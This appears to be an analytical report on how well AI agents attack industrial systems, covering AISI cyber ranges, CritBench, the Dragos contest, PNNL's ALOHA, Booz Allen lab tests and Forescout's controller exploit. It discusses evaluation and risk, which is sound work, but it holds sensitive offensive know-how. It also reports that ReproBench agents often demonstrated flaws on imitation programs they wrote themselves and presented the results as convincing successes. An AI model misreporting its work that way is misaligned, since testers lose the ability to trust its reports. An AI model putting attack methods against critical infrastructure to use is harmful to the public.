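AISI summarizes results on its short tasks with a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. METR, a research nonprofit, developed the approach for software work. In June 2025, *extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025), a study by an independent researcher, applied it to five hacking benchmarks. The best models at the time had a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a person six minutes, and that length was doubling about every five months.

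AISI assigns each task a completion time, based on timing human experts for more than a third of the tasks and on expert estimates for the rest. It then runs each model on the tasks under its 2.5-million-token cap and records how often the model succeeds. From these success rates, it estimates the task length at which the model would succeed 80 percent of the time. This estimate was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

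The last step is to fit an exponential curve to the horizons of the most capable models over time:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

Here H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then, and d is the doubling time. AISI estimated d at 8 months in November 2025. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. A 16-minute horizon would grow in a year to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster rate.

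A horizon is an average over a particular set of tasks, and models fail some tasks that people finish quickly. It also depends heavily on the token budget. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, measured horizons using 291 tasks, ten professional experts and a 50 percent threshold, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The firm found that GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million.

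Estimates of the doubling time vary less than estimates of the horizons. Lyptus found 5.7 months for the period since 2024, and AISI calculates 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks. AISI's estimate from its own data stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. This agreement makes it fairly likely that hacking ability was doubling about twice a year or faster up to early 2026, although all these groups use the same method and could therefore make the same mistakes.

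AISI's tasks were too short to measure the next models' horizons precisely. Estimating a horizon requires tasks long enough for the model to fail some of them. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview did even better than GPT-5.5 on the six longest, solving all of them on every attempt under the token cap. AISI could tell that these models' horizons were long but not where their reliability would start to fall, so the margins of error became very wide at the upper end. Without the cap, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

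In May 2026 AISI could not say whether the two models were a one-time jump or the start of a faster trend. The 4.7-month figure predates both, so it is a poor guide to the models of late 2026. Longer tasks would help, but someone has to time human experts on them, and AISI already has few such timings for its six longest tasks. Harder ranges are another option, though the two newest OpenAI models both solve Zero Energy every time, so its success rate no longer separates them.

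### What ten attempts can show

Range results often come from ten runs per model, so chance can affect them a lot. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial range. That suggests a success rate of 30 percent, but the exact 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 7 percent to 65 percent, so the model might succeed rarely or more than half the time.

Mythos Preview succeeded in three of its ten attempts at Cooling Tower, while every other model in Epoch AI's June 2026 summary had succeeded in none of its ten. The difference between Mythos Preview and any one of the other models is not statistically significant. If two models are equally good and three of their 20 runs succeed, the chance that all three successes belong to the first model is 120 in 1,140, or about 0.105. The chance that they all belong to the second is the same, so Fisher's exact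 test gives a p-value of about 0.21, above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

The models may still differ in ability. Ten runs are too few to detect anything but a large difference, and other tests also favored Mythos Preview. Combining results from several models can make a difference easier to detect. If three other models had each failed ten times, the comparison would be 3 in 10 against 0 in 30, and the p-value would fall to about 0.01.

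GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy, but its true success rate could still be as low as about 74 percent. All 12 runs were on the same network, so they are better evidence of how reliably the model can repeat that attack than of how well it would do on other networks.

Long attacks add a different problem, because small failure rates compound. If the steps are independent, an agent that succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time will complete a seven-step chain about 48 percent of the time (0.9⁷) and a 32-step chain about 3 percent of the time. Raising its reliability to 98 percent per step would raise the 32-step figure to about 52 percent. A modest improvement in a model can therefore look like a large jump in ability when testers count only completed attacks.

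Real agents can do better than this arithmetic implies, because an agent that notices a failed step can often try again. They can also do worse, because one early misunderstanding can ruin every later step.

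## Do AI models understand industrial protocols and processes?

Someone who knows an industrial protocol can send a device a message that it will accept, but predicting what the plant will do next requires knowledge of the process. For example, an attacker could open a circuit breaker in a power grid with protocol knowledge alone. They would need process knowledge to tell whether a town will lose power or another line will carry the load.

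Models have had many chances to learn the common protocols from manuals and standards. Process knowledge is harder to get, and Help Net Security notes that people usually need years in an industry to learn how to wreck a plant. Three tests from 2025 and 2026 bear on whether AI could supply that knowledge. They cover work with substation equipment, an industrial security contest and attack planning.

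### Reading a substation's files and operating its devices

A substation switches power lines on and off and changes their voltage. In a digital substation, the devices that measure current and trip the breakers communicate over a network, using formats from an international standard. CritBench, which Keppler and colleagues released in April 2026, consists of 81 tasks set in digital substations.

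Thirty of the tasks use configuration files from real hardware. These files list a substation's equipment and describe how it fits together. An agent might have to count the functions that protect against excess current, or compare versions of a file to spot an unauthorized change. Another 30 tasks use recorded network traffic, and the agent may have to identify which device sent a given stream of measurements. In the 21 live tasks, the agent has to take an inventory of the simulated device or change its state.

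The testers ran OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the smaller GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, and two Chinese open-weight models, Qwen3.5 and MiniMax M2.5. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's controls. The table shows success rates in percent, first without and then with a set of tools made for substation equipment.

| Type of task | GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5 | MiniMax M2.5 | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 nano |
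|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration files (30) | 95.7 → 94.7 | 80.5 → 96.9 | 86.4 → 97.4 | 78.3 → 96.1 | 46.7 → 79.1 |
| Recorded traffic (30) | 85.0 → 93.3 | 90.0 → 86.7 | 75.0 → 86.7 | 76.7 → 83.3 | 23.3 → 33.3 |
| Live device (21) | 60.1 → 98.1 | 25.5 → 82.4 | 31.2 → 82.6 | 48.3 → 76.6 | 39.9 → 57.2 |
| All 81 tasks | 82.5 → 95.1 | 69.8 → 89.4 | 67.9 → 89.6 | 69.9 → 86.3 | 36.3 → 56.5 |

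Without the tools, GPT-5.1 got nearly all the configuration tasks right but only 60 percent of the live ones, and Qwen3.5 dropped from 90 percent on recorded traffic to about 25 percent on the live device. Agents often picked the wrong value to change. When a device returned something unfamiliar, or failed without an error message, the open-weight models tended to repeat themselves.

The tools closed most of this gap. They raised scores on the live tasks by 17 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model, and with them GPT-5.1 did better on the live device than on recorded traffic. The models may have already understood what to do and struggled only to put it into the exact form the device required. The tools may also have contained some of the knowledge the models would otherwise have needed. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, but the tools can't have contained all of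 the knowledge, because GPT-5 nano had them too and still failed more than 40 percent of the live tasks.

Keppler and colleagues describe the results more pessimistically than their table warrants. They write that agents consistently failed at targeted changes to a live device, which seems to conflict with GPT-5.1's score of 98 percent. The description presumably applies to runs without the tools and to the weaker models. Some overall averages elsewhere in the paper, including 86.4 percent for GPT-5.1 in a chart, match neither column of the table. The table's totals look more reliable because they equal the averages of the three task types weighted by number of tasks.

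Small differences between the scores mean little. One traffic task is worth 3.3 points, so Qwen3.5's apparent decline with the tools is a difference of one task. GPT-5 nano beat both open-weight models on the live device without tools, although it was far worse at reading. With only 21 live tasks, that result may reflect chance more than the models' abilities.

The tasks are also short. GPT-5.1's median run took 25 seconds, used about 17,400 tokens and cost three cents, whereas AISI allows 2.5 million tokens even for its short hacking tasks. CritBench therefore doesn't test whether an agent could keep track of a whole substation for hours. That would probably be harder, because in tasks that required linking information from different parts of the network, the open-weight and smaller models often lost track of the context, and GPT-5.1 had only moderate success.

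The simulated device runs publicly available protocol software, which may behave differently from a manufacturer's own. A more basic limit on what the test shows about process knowledge is that the testers told the agent what to achieve. For instance, a task might name the breaker to switch and leave the agent to find out how. The testers had already decided which change would matter to the grid, the part that requires an engineer.

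None of the five models was among the best by late 2026. GPT-5.1 with the tools fell short of a perfect score by the equivalent of about four tasks, so CritBench in its present form can measure little further progress. Keppler and colleagues plan to add real hardware and physical processes.

### An agent among a thousand human teams

Unlike CritBench, the Dragos contest of October 2025 has human scores for comparison. Human teams attempted the same challenges as CAI, an AI agent from the Spanish company Alias Robotics. CAI ran mainly on the company's own model, alias1, though its operators sometimes added other companies' models.

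Alias Robotics, which makes CAI, wrote the report on its performance and has a commercial interest in the result. The company advertises the result as proof that AI security testing is viable for critical infrastructure. It puts the cost of the 24-hour exercise at €1.44, which presumably excludes pay for the staff who helped. In the report, the company is fairly open about how it ran the agent and includes enough data to check the main claims.

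CAI started slowly, partly because the opening challenges were short and people had to fetch each one and submit CAI's answer. It then solved 14 challenges in six hours. It led between hours 7 and 8, with 11,700 points at hour 7 to 10,900 for each of the two closest human teams. By hour 10 a human team was ahead again. CAI solved its last challenge after about 20 hours and finished sixth.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues emphasize that CAI earned its first 10,000 points at a rate 37 percent above the average for the top five human teams. Much of that difference comes from the team that eventually finished second, which needed more than 20 hours to reach 10,000 points. Without that team, CAI's advantage shrinks to about 18 percent. CAI reached 10,000 points only ten minutes before the fastest human team.

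CAI's brief lead may have been smaller in the official scoring than in the published scores, which leave out the points teams lost for using hints. CAI's operators gave it every available hint at the start of each challenge. The hints also make the contest a weaker test of what the agent knew on its own.

CAI probably lost little by stopping halfway, despite what its makers suggest. Only two challenges remained. No team solved the first, and CAI had already tried several approaches to the second, with human help, and failed. The second challenge was about industrial hardware, and only the top three teams solved it. A single failure is weak evidence, but it came in one of the contest's most specialized categories.

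Much of CAI's score came from general security skills. It earned 5,800 of its 18,900 points on challenges involving recorded industrial traffic and industrial hardware, and another 5,800 on forensics, which means examining the traces that intruders leave behind. Four trivia questions were worth 800. The report's worked example, a 400-point challenge about a suspicious program, required no knowledge of industry. After a hint that the solution was simple, CAI found the answer in about 90 seconds by searching the file for readable text.

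The traffic challenges are better evidence. CAI solved all five, which involved common industrial protocols, so the agent could evidently make sense of what controllers were sending. This agrees with the CritBench results. But the human teams were security practitioners and researchers, so keeping pace with them doesn't show that an agent knows a plant as well as the engineers who run it. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also acknowledge that contest puzzles always have a solution and that wrong answers have no consequences.

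When the researchers tried some of the same challenges with Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, it refused several. They present this as an advantage of CAI. That may well be true for a security analyst, but a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task. The same problem may affect the scores in the third test.

### Ninety percent on paper

Frenos, a cybersecurity company, tested whether models can plan an attack on an industrial system from start to finish. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that the company ran nearly 17,000 tests on ten models. In 2,520 of them, Frenos gave the model information about potential targets, and the model had to put together a complete plan for reaching a specific objective.

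Three of the ten models produced a successful plan in roughly 90 percent of attempts. Three others, which the researchers considered frontier models, succeeded in 17.9 to 31.9 percent. The best open-weight model from outside the United States succeeded in 36.2 percent, and the best American open-weight model in 5.2 percent.

These groups are confusing because Sabin describes top-tier frontier models as dangerously good at planning attacks, yet the models that the researchers labeled "frontier" did worse than a foreign open-weight model. Frenos may have put the three leaders in a class above "frontier", or the word may cover models of different ages and sizes. Frenos did not name any of the models, so we can't tell from the published figures which explanation is right. The figures do show that the three leaders were not open-weight, because no open-weight model scored above 36.2 percent.

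Refusals might explain some of the low scores. Sabin does not report whether Frenos switched off the models' safeguards or how it counted refusals. If refusals were common, a model could have scored 20 percent because it refused questions it was able to answer, and the gap between the leaders and the rest would be a poor measure of their knowledge.

Chance is a less likely explanation. If Frenos divided the attempts evenly, each model had 252, and a 90 percent success rate would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, far smaller than for cyber range results, which often come from ten runs. The margin would be wider if many attempts repeated the same few scenarios. A large sample can't correct for a bad scoring rule, and Sabin does not explain who judged the plans or what they had to contain, so it is hard to know what the leading models' 90 percent success rate means.

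Harry Thomas, co-founder and chief technology officer of Frenos, told Sabin that the researchers used a relatively simple setup and that a more capable harness could have helped the models. That seems likely, given how much the tools mattered in CritBench. So the scores may understate how well these models can plan, but they don't show that any of the plans would have worked.

### Why a plan is weaker evidence than an attack

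Someone judging a plan on paper can check that its steps follow from the information provided, or compare it with an expert's answer. Neither check will catch a mistake in the information itself, such as a drawing that is years out of date or a set point that a technician has since changed. During a real attack, the mistake would become apparent when the equipment responded differently than planned or did not respond at all.

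Writing a plan also doesn't require an agent to carry it out, and two agents with equally good plans could have very different chances of completing them. At the 60 percent success rate that GPT-5.1 reached on CritBench's live tasks without the tools, an agent would complete a seven-step attack only about 3 percent of the time (0.6⁷), if the steps were independent. At the 98 percent rate that GPT-5.1 reached with the tools, the figure would be about 87 percent.

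Researchers at Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon University found a similar problem in 2025, in attacks on simulated networks with dozens of machines. Models without special cybersecurity training could succeed at these attacks when the researchers gave them software that turned their ideas into working commands. The software did much to solve the problem of carrying out an attack, which was separate from the problem of devising one.

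A paper test also leaves out the other equipment, safety systems and operators that would react in a real plant. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes a seven-step industrial range where an agent has to carry out its attack. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) covers Booz Allen laboratory tests where an agent did so on physical equipment.

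A planning test can also make a model look less dangerous than it is. An agent working in a network can notice that a step has failed and try something else, whereas evaluators usually judge a written plan only once. A model that can plan but not act could also help a skilled intruder who knows nothing about water treatment, since that person may need only a correct plan.

### Do the models supply process knowledge?

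There is good evidence that AI models understand industrial protocols. Models that were no longer the best by late 2026 could read industrial files and traffic, and could operate a simulated device when given suitable tools. An attacker probably no longer needs to spend months learning protocols to send valid commands to common equipment. However, this was never the main obstacle, because many controllers execute any command that reaches them.

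The tests also suggest that models can make use of stolen documents. Several models scored near 100 percent on CritBench tasks such as counting a substation's devices and identifying its voltage levels, using the configuration files of real products. Interpreting such files once required a specialist, but a model can apparently do at least the routine part in under a minute. The hacking group Voltzite took files of this kind from American pipeline operations, though a pipeline's files would differ from a substation's. Extracting facts from a file is also easier than judging which of them matter.

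Whether models can predict the physical effects of an attack is still mostly an open question. CritBench specified the effects itself, and the Dragos contest was mostly about investigating intrusions. Frenos came closest, because its models had to connect a set of facts about a target to an objective. If the judges were experienced plant engineers who checked the physical reasoning, the 90 percent result would be strong evidence that the best models have a good deal of process knowledge. If they checked only whether the plan followed a plausible route through the network, it would be evidence of ordinary hacking skill.

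Security experts told Alspach (2026), in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*, that the expertise needed to attack operational technology (OT) has often discouraged hackers, and that powerful AI models are dramatically lowering this barrier. Some of these experts are from companies that sell security services, but they see more OT systems than most researchers do. The test results support their view more clearly for protocols than for processes.

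None of the three tests measured uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. A test of uplift would need to recruit people who can hack but have never worked in a plant, give half of them a model, and ask all of them to predict how a simulated process responds to a given change. Plant engineers could attempt the same problems for comparison. If the people with a model did nearly as well as the engineers, the years of experience that Help Net Security describes would no longer offer much protection.

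## How far do agents get in simulated and laboratory industrial networks?

In three tests from 2025 and 2026, agents attempted whole attacks on industrial targets, instead of just writing a plan or operating a single device. Researchers at an American national laboratory had an agent rebuild a known attack on a model water plant. AISI gave agents a foothold in a simulated industrial network and left them to find their own way through it. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested agents in a laboratory with physical equipment. Agents succeeded at least some of the time in all three tests, but some had far more help than others, so the results are hard to compare.

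### Rebuilding a known attack on a model water plant

Defenders can test whether a new attack would work on their own systems by repeating it on a copy of those systems, a practice called adversary emulation. They usually start from a written account of what the attackers did, which someone has to turn back into a working attack. For a sophisticated attack, this can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars, according to *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) from the US Department of Energy's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL).

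PNNL built an agent called ALOHA, which uses Claude as its model, to do the job faster. A person describes the attack in plain English, and ALOHA works out the steps, runs them and tries to fix whatever goes wrong. The defenders then add protections and rerun the attack to see whether the protections stop it. They do this offline, on an isolated system.

In summer 2025, researchers used ALOHA, running on Claude Sonnet 4, to rebuild an attack of more than 100 steps against a model water treatment plant that PNNL operates for CISA. PNNL estimates that this took ALOHA three hours and would take people several weeks, according to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*.

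Three hours works out to less than two minutes per step. Loc Truong, who led the project, says a small action that takes a person several minutes might take ALOHA a millisecond. If so, ALOHA must have spent most of the three hours on something else, perhaps deciding what to do next or recovering from errors.

Comparing ALOHA's three hours with several weeks of human work is fair for a defender but less useful for judging the danger. The weeks cover writing and debugging an attack from scratch, while the three hours presumably leave out the time the researchers spent building ALOHA. PNNL can reuse ALOHA on the next attack, but an attacker would first have to build something similar. The figure for people is also an estimate, not a timed result. Kristopher Willis, another of the researchers, gave an even larger ratio in SIGNAL Media's *AI Reinvents Complex Cyber Attack Replication for Critical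 Infrastructure Protection*, saying that working through a ransomware gang's leaked manual once took a person 20 to 30 days and that ALOHA can do it in about an hour.

Much of ALOHA's ability came from its harness. The researchers wrote tools in advance that made it easier for Claude to act on a computer network, so the model mainly had to choose what to do. The model, Sonnet 4, was no longer one of Anthropic's best when the company described the test. This suggests that an older model with good tools can get through a very long attack, at least when it has information about what the attack is supposed to look like.

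In one run, Claude also noticed that an unreliable tool had failed and switched to a different known technique. Truong told SIGNAL Media that when a broken connection kept ALOHA from downloading a file the team had prepared, ALOHA found a way to do without it. Such recovery matters a great deal in a 100-step attack, because small failure rates compound.

The test's main limit is that ALOHA was following a description of an attack, so it didn't have to choose a target or work out which change would harm the plant. Most attackers lack that knowledge. PNNL, Anthropic and SIGNAL Media also don't report a success rate or describe what happened to the simulated plant's pumps or water. The test is good evidence that AI can speed up a known attack, but it has little bearing on whether AI can devise a new one.

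ALOHA rebuilds attacks for defenders, but attackers could use it too. Truong would like to release it as open-source software, while Willis is reluctant to promise that, citing several obstacles. A release would need official approval, and the researchers would have to show that the software is safe to publish.

### Cooling Tower defeats the first models

In AISI's Cooling Tower, an agent is given a starting point inside the network and an objective, and has to find the route itself. It has to get through ordinary IT systems before it can reach the industrial control system. AISI allows 100 million tokens per attempt, about a hundred times what ALOHA generated in one of PNNL's tests, although AISI's limit also covers the text that an agent reads.

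AISI builds its ranges with weaknesses that are common in real organizations, such as outdated software and reused passwords. The ranges record alarms, but nobody responds to them.

The first version of Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete the Cooling Tower range in April 2026 because it got stuck in the IT sections. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 failed a few weeks later. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 also had trouble with the IT steps rather than the control system, and describes the range as having seven steps.

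GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview did about equally well on AISI's hardest short tasks, passing 71.4 percent and 68.6 percent of them, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated office network, in 2 of 10 attempts. Both models were strong at hacking by the standards of the time, but they still failed at the ordinary part of an industrial attack.

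Both models got stuck before the test could measure their skill with industrial equipment, as AISI pointed out for Mythos Preview. Their failures are evidence about plants that an attacker can reach only through the office network, and don't show how the models would do against a plant whose controllers are connected directly to the internet.

### One version of one model succeeds

In May 2026, the newer version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI reported that this version also completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the April version.

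AISI concluded that a model can improve notably without a new release. A customer or regulator who read in April that Mythos Preview could not complete an industrial attack would have been out of date about a month later, even though the model's name had not changed. Some of the change may be chance, since ten attempts give only a rough estimate. GPT-5.5's result on The Last Ones also rose slightly, from 2 in 10 in AISI's April results to 3 in 10 in May.

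Cooling Tower has only seven steps, but they seem to be larger or more difficult than those of the 32-step range. The newer Mythos Preview completed the 32-step range in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. If the steps within each range were independent and equally difficult, its success rate per step would be about 98 percent on the 32-step range and about 84 percent on Cooling Tower. The builders of each range decide what counts as a step, so steps can differ in size between ranges.

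The completion rate doesn't show which part of the range was hardest for the newer version, and AISI's May post charts progress step by step for The Last Ones but not for Cooling Tower. The seven failed attempts might have ended in the IT sections, as in April, or after the agent had reached the control system. If they all ended in the IT sections, the model succeeded every time it reached the industrial equipment, and that part was easier for it than the IT sections. If most of them ended at the control system, a lack of specialist knowledge was still holding the model back. These possibilities have very different implications for plant owners.

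Even a successful run requires less of the agent than an attack on a real plant would, because AISI sets the end state and the agent doesn't have to decide what would do the most harm.

### Later models don't repeat it

As of July 2026, Mythos Preview was still the only model that had completed Cooling Tower, although AISI had tested newer ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reproduces AISI's findings on an early version of that model. Opus 5 completed The Last Ones in 8 of 10 attempts. On Doing Life, a newer office range with some basic defenses, it reached step 22 of 23, further than any model before it. But it didn't complete Cooling Tower, and its best attempts captured three of the range's five flags.

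Opus 5's result is less surprising than it sounds, because Anthropic regards it as a weaker hacker than Mythos 5. Oddly, Mythos 5 completed fewer steps of Cooling Tower on average than Opus 5, and both completed fewer than Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5 was well ahead of Opus 5. It produced 132 complete exploits on ExploitBench, compared with 99 for Opus 5. On CyScenarioBench, a test of multi-stage operations developed by the security company Irregular, it solved 47.0 percent, compared with 33.7 percent for Opus 5.

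Chance could explain some of this, since a model that could complete Cooling Tower one time in ten would still fail ten attempts in a row about 35 percent of the time. The range may also depend on one or two difficult steps that happened to suit Mythos Preview. With a single industrial range, it is hard to tell whether a model is bad at industrial attacks in general or only at this one. AISI judged that Opus 5 could attack small office networks with weak security, but drew "no strong conclusion" about its ability to attack OT.

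Anthropic did not let ordinary customers use Mythos Preview, the model that had succeeded, largely because of its hacking skills, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). So the May result showed what AI could do under AISI's conditions, but most attackers did not have access to that model at the time.

These results are also old by the standards of late 2026. In December, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded on Zero Energy, a hardened office network, when given only an objective. Zorz reported that the models devised experiments, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

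Zero Energy has no industrial equipment, so a result on it can't replace one on Cooling Tower. But the two newer models could probably get through the IT sections that stopped Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April easily. Their success on Zero Energy is weaker evidence about the industrial part, though an agent that can get through an unfamiliar office system by experimenting may be able to do the same with an unfamiliar control system. The July failures are no reason for reassurance about models released since then.

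### Booz Allen moves real equipment

In October 2026, Booz Allen reported a test it ran in an isolated OT laboratory. According to Townsend, AI models met every objective in eight scenarios. They navigated unfamiliar industrial systems, adapted when blocked, and moved physical equipment within minutes. They went from a compromise at the network's perimeter to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes.

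Reports differ on what the 16-minute figure covers. Daws (2026), in *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes*, applies it to both breaching the control network and manipulating the equipment, whereas Townsend applies it only to reaching the network. The difference may be small, because many controllers obey any command that reaches them, so an agent on the control network might need very little extra time to manipulate the equipment.

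Coverage of the test also calls the models "super intelligence." Booz Allen, which publishes an index of models' hacking ability, now uses this term for AI in general, so it doesn't mean that the models were more capable than people.

The test was more realistic than a simulation because real equipment moved, but moving a valve or a motor is not the hard part of an industrial attack. It matters more that the models could work in unfamiliar systems, because the differences between plants have been one of industry's main protections.

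The headline result leaves out which models were tested, how many runs they had and what defenses they faced, any of which could change its meaning. The number of runs matters because "met every objective" can describe different levels of reliability. Suppose the testers allowed ten attempts at each scenario and counted an objective as met if any attempt succeeded. A model that succeeded 30 percent of the time, as Mythos Preview did on Cooling Tower, would meet a given objective about 97 percent of the time and all eight about 80 percent of the time. If each scenario had only one run, meeting all eight objectives would be much stronger evidence of reliability.

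A network's perimeter is its outer edge, where it meets the internet or another company's systems. If the agent already had access there when timing began, the 16 minutes don't include the time needed to break in. Breaking in may be quick at a utility if a supplier's stolen login is circulating, and slow at a well-run refinery.

The agents' speed in Booz Allen's laboratory probably reflects the network as much as the models. On the hardened Zero Energy range, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took nearly 60 times as long, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours, at a cost of $429 per success. Any obstacles the agents met in the laboratory can't have delayed them for long, but the laboratory might still resemble many real plants, because Dragos often finds poor separation between office and control networks.

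Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the subject. According to ExecutiveBiz, it introduced a product alongside a report on the danger from AI attackers. The product lays false trails in a network to lead such attackers away from important systems. This interest is a reason to want the success rates and the list of defenses before treating the result as typical of industry, though not a reason to doubt that the equipment moved.

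### Why the results differ so much

The table compares the three designs.

| | PNNL water plant | AISI Cooling Tower | Booz Allen laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Summer 2025 | April to July 2026 | Reported October 2026 |
| Models | Claude Sonnet 4 | Mythos Preview (two versions), GPT-5.5, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and others | "Frontier" models |
| Target | Model of a water treatment plant | Simulated company network with an industrial control system | Isolated laboratory with physical equipment |
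| Agent's task | Rebuild an attack from a written description | Find a route to a set objective | Meet set objectives in eight scenarios |
| Starting point | Description of the attack and ready-made tools | Foothold inside the network | Compromise at the perimeter, for the 16-minute figure |
| Defenses | Protections that the defenders want to test | Alarms recorded, but no response | Not in the headline result |
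| Number of runs | More than one | Ten for the version that succeeded | Not in the headline result |
| Outcome | More than 100 steps in three hours | 3 of 10 attempts by one version; no other model had completed it by July | Every objective met; control network reached in just over 16 minutes |

In the table, the agent tested in 2025 needed a description of the attack, while agents tested in late 2026 met every objective on their own. Models improved a great deal over that period, as AISI's office ranges show. But the industrial tests can't show how much of the difference is due to better models, because each used a different target and gave the agent a different amount of help. Cooling Tower is the only one of the three with published results for several models on the same target, and there the newer models did worse than an older one.

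The harness could account for part of the difference. Booz Allen argues that risk should no longer be judged by individual models, because a model short of the frontier can do real harm with suitable tools and memory, ExecutiveBiz reports. PNNL's result supports this view, though Booz Allen has a commercial interest in it because it sells protection against such attackers. Sonnet 4 would have compared poorly with Mythos Preview, but it completed more than 100 steps because people had supplied the plan and many of the tools. Testing a model without a plan or tools will therefore underestimate what a skilled team could do with it, while results from a test that supplies both can't show what a beginner could do.

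The tests also differ in how much of the plant an agent had to understand. ALOHA could rely on the description it was given, and AISI chose the end state in Cooling Tower. Booz Allen's models had to make sense of unfamiliar equipment, which requires something closer to the knowledge an attacker needs for Stage 2. But moving a piece of equipment on command is a modest objective. To cause lasting damage, an attacker may have to hold a process outside its limits while a separate safety system acts to shut it down and operators investigate.

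A laboratory is also much smaller than most plants. An agent can investigate a handful of controllers in minutes, but a refinery has thousands of instruments, and many of the important facts about them are in drawings or known to its engineers. Running the same agents on industrial networks of increasing size would show how quickly investigation time grows, and so how much a plant is still protected by being complicated and different from other plants.

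## Can AI models exploit flaws in industrial devices?

Many controllers execute any command they receive, but a flaw in a controller's software is still useful to an attacker when the device requires a password or when its normal commands don't allow what the attacker wants to do. The most direct public evidence on whether AI can exploit such flaws is a single 2026 experiment, in which Claude succeeded with a lot of expert help and later accidentally destroyed the device.

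### Why a controller is a harder target than a website

Otto (2026), in *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, describes finding a critical flaw in a plug-in used by more than 40,000 websites, in six hours, with two free AI models and no coding experience. Website software suits this kind of work because a model can often read its source code and run a copy on an ordinary computer. A failed attempt usually produces an error message to learn from, and the attacker can restart the program and try again.

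A controller offers few of these advantages. Its processor is often a different type from a PC's. Its manufacturer usually keeps the source code secret, so an analyst has to work from the firmware, the compiled software built into the device. The analyst often can't pause the device to inspect its memory. A faulty exploit may make the controller stop responding, which gives little clue about what went wrong, and the controller may never start again.

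Running the firmware on an ordinary computer would avoid some of these problems, but firmware often depends on hardware that the computer lacks. *ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can get around this. It gave five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the public reference numbers of 30 known flaws. For each flaw, a model had three tries to find the right firmware, get it running and demonstrate the flaw on it.

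The agents succeeded in only 8 of the 150 combinations of model and flaw, and those successes covered five flaws. The agents were good at looking up facts about a flaw but rarely got the device's software to run. In 45 percent of runs, they wrote a program that imitated the device and demonstrated the flaw on that instead. The results often looked convincing, so a tester who read only the agents' reports could have mistaken many failures for successes.

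GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, accounted for five of the eight successes, while GPT-5.5 had one. He et al. attribute GLM-5.2's lead to persistence in searching for firmware and better backup plans. All five models used the same harness, and a different harness might have changed the ranking. The devices were mostly home routers and cameras, and none were industrial controllers. The agents also had no physical device to test on.

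### Adapting an exploit to another controller

In an experiment reported in September 2026, the security company Forescout asked Claude to adapt an exploit for one industrial controller to a similar model from the same manufacturer. Forescout's researchers had written the original exploit, which let them run their own code on the first controller. Claude had that exploit, the second controller's firmware and the physical device, but no source code and no way to look inside the device while it was running.

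After at least one failed session, Claude Sonnet 4.6 confirmed that the second controller had the flaw and crashed it. Getting the controller to run an attacker's code was much harder. The model followed false leads and analyzed unrelated parts of the firmware, and several sessions reached the limit on how much text it could handle. The researchers then switched to Claude Opus 4.6, told it to ask for help when it was unsure, and pointed it to the right part of the firmware. With their help, it worked out why its attempts were failing and produced a working exploit.

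Daniel dos Santos, vice president of research at Forescout's Vedere Labs, told Cybersecurity Dive that the AI "did not manage to construct the exploit entirely autonomously." It needed a researcher's help to focus on what to exploit and how.

The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in fees. These figures exclude the earlier stages and the researchers' pay. Forescout acknowledges that the same researcher could have adapted the exploit faster and more cheaply without AI.

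Most of the fee probably paid for processing the session's growing history again at each step. Claude generated about 1.3 million tokens in the final stage, which would cost only about $33 at the price Forescout quoted for Opus 4.6 in April 2026. A model that made fewer mistakes would have less history to process, so the cost of such work could fall quickly as models improve.

Once Claude had solved the main problem, it took only 12 minutes to produce two demonstrations in which the controller sent messages on command. Forescout concludes that getting the exploit to work on a particular device takes the most effort, and that an attacker's later steps are much easier to automate. The researchers tried only one new device, so it isn't clear whether a third device would have taken another eight hours or only a few minutes.

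When the researchers first asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to locate the known flaw, it pointed to a different one. Their manual review suggested that this could be a separate, unreported flaw, and they set it aside for later study.

Claude showed real technical ability in the experiment, because it had to make sense of unfamiliar machine code with very little feedback. But the researchers already knew about the flaw and had a working exploit for a closely related device. Finding and exploiting a flaw in a controller from scratch would be considerably harder. Opus 4.6 was no longer one of the best models by September, though, and a newer one might have needed less help.

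### A year of progress on easier targets

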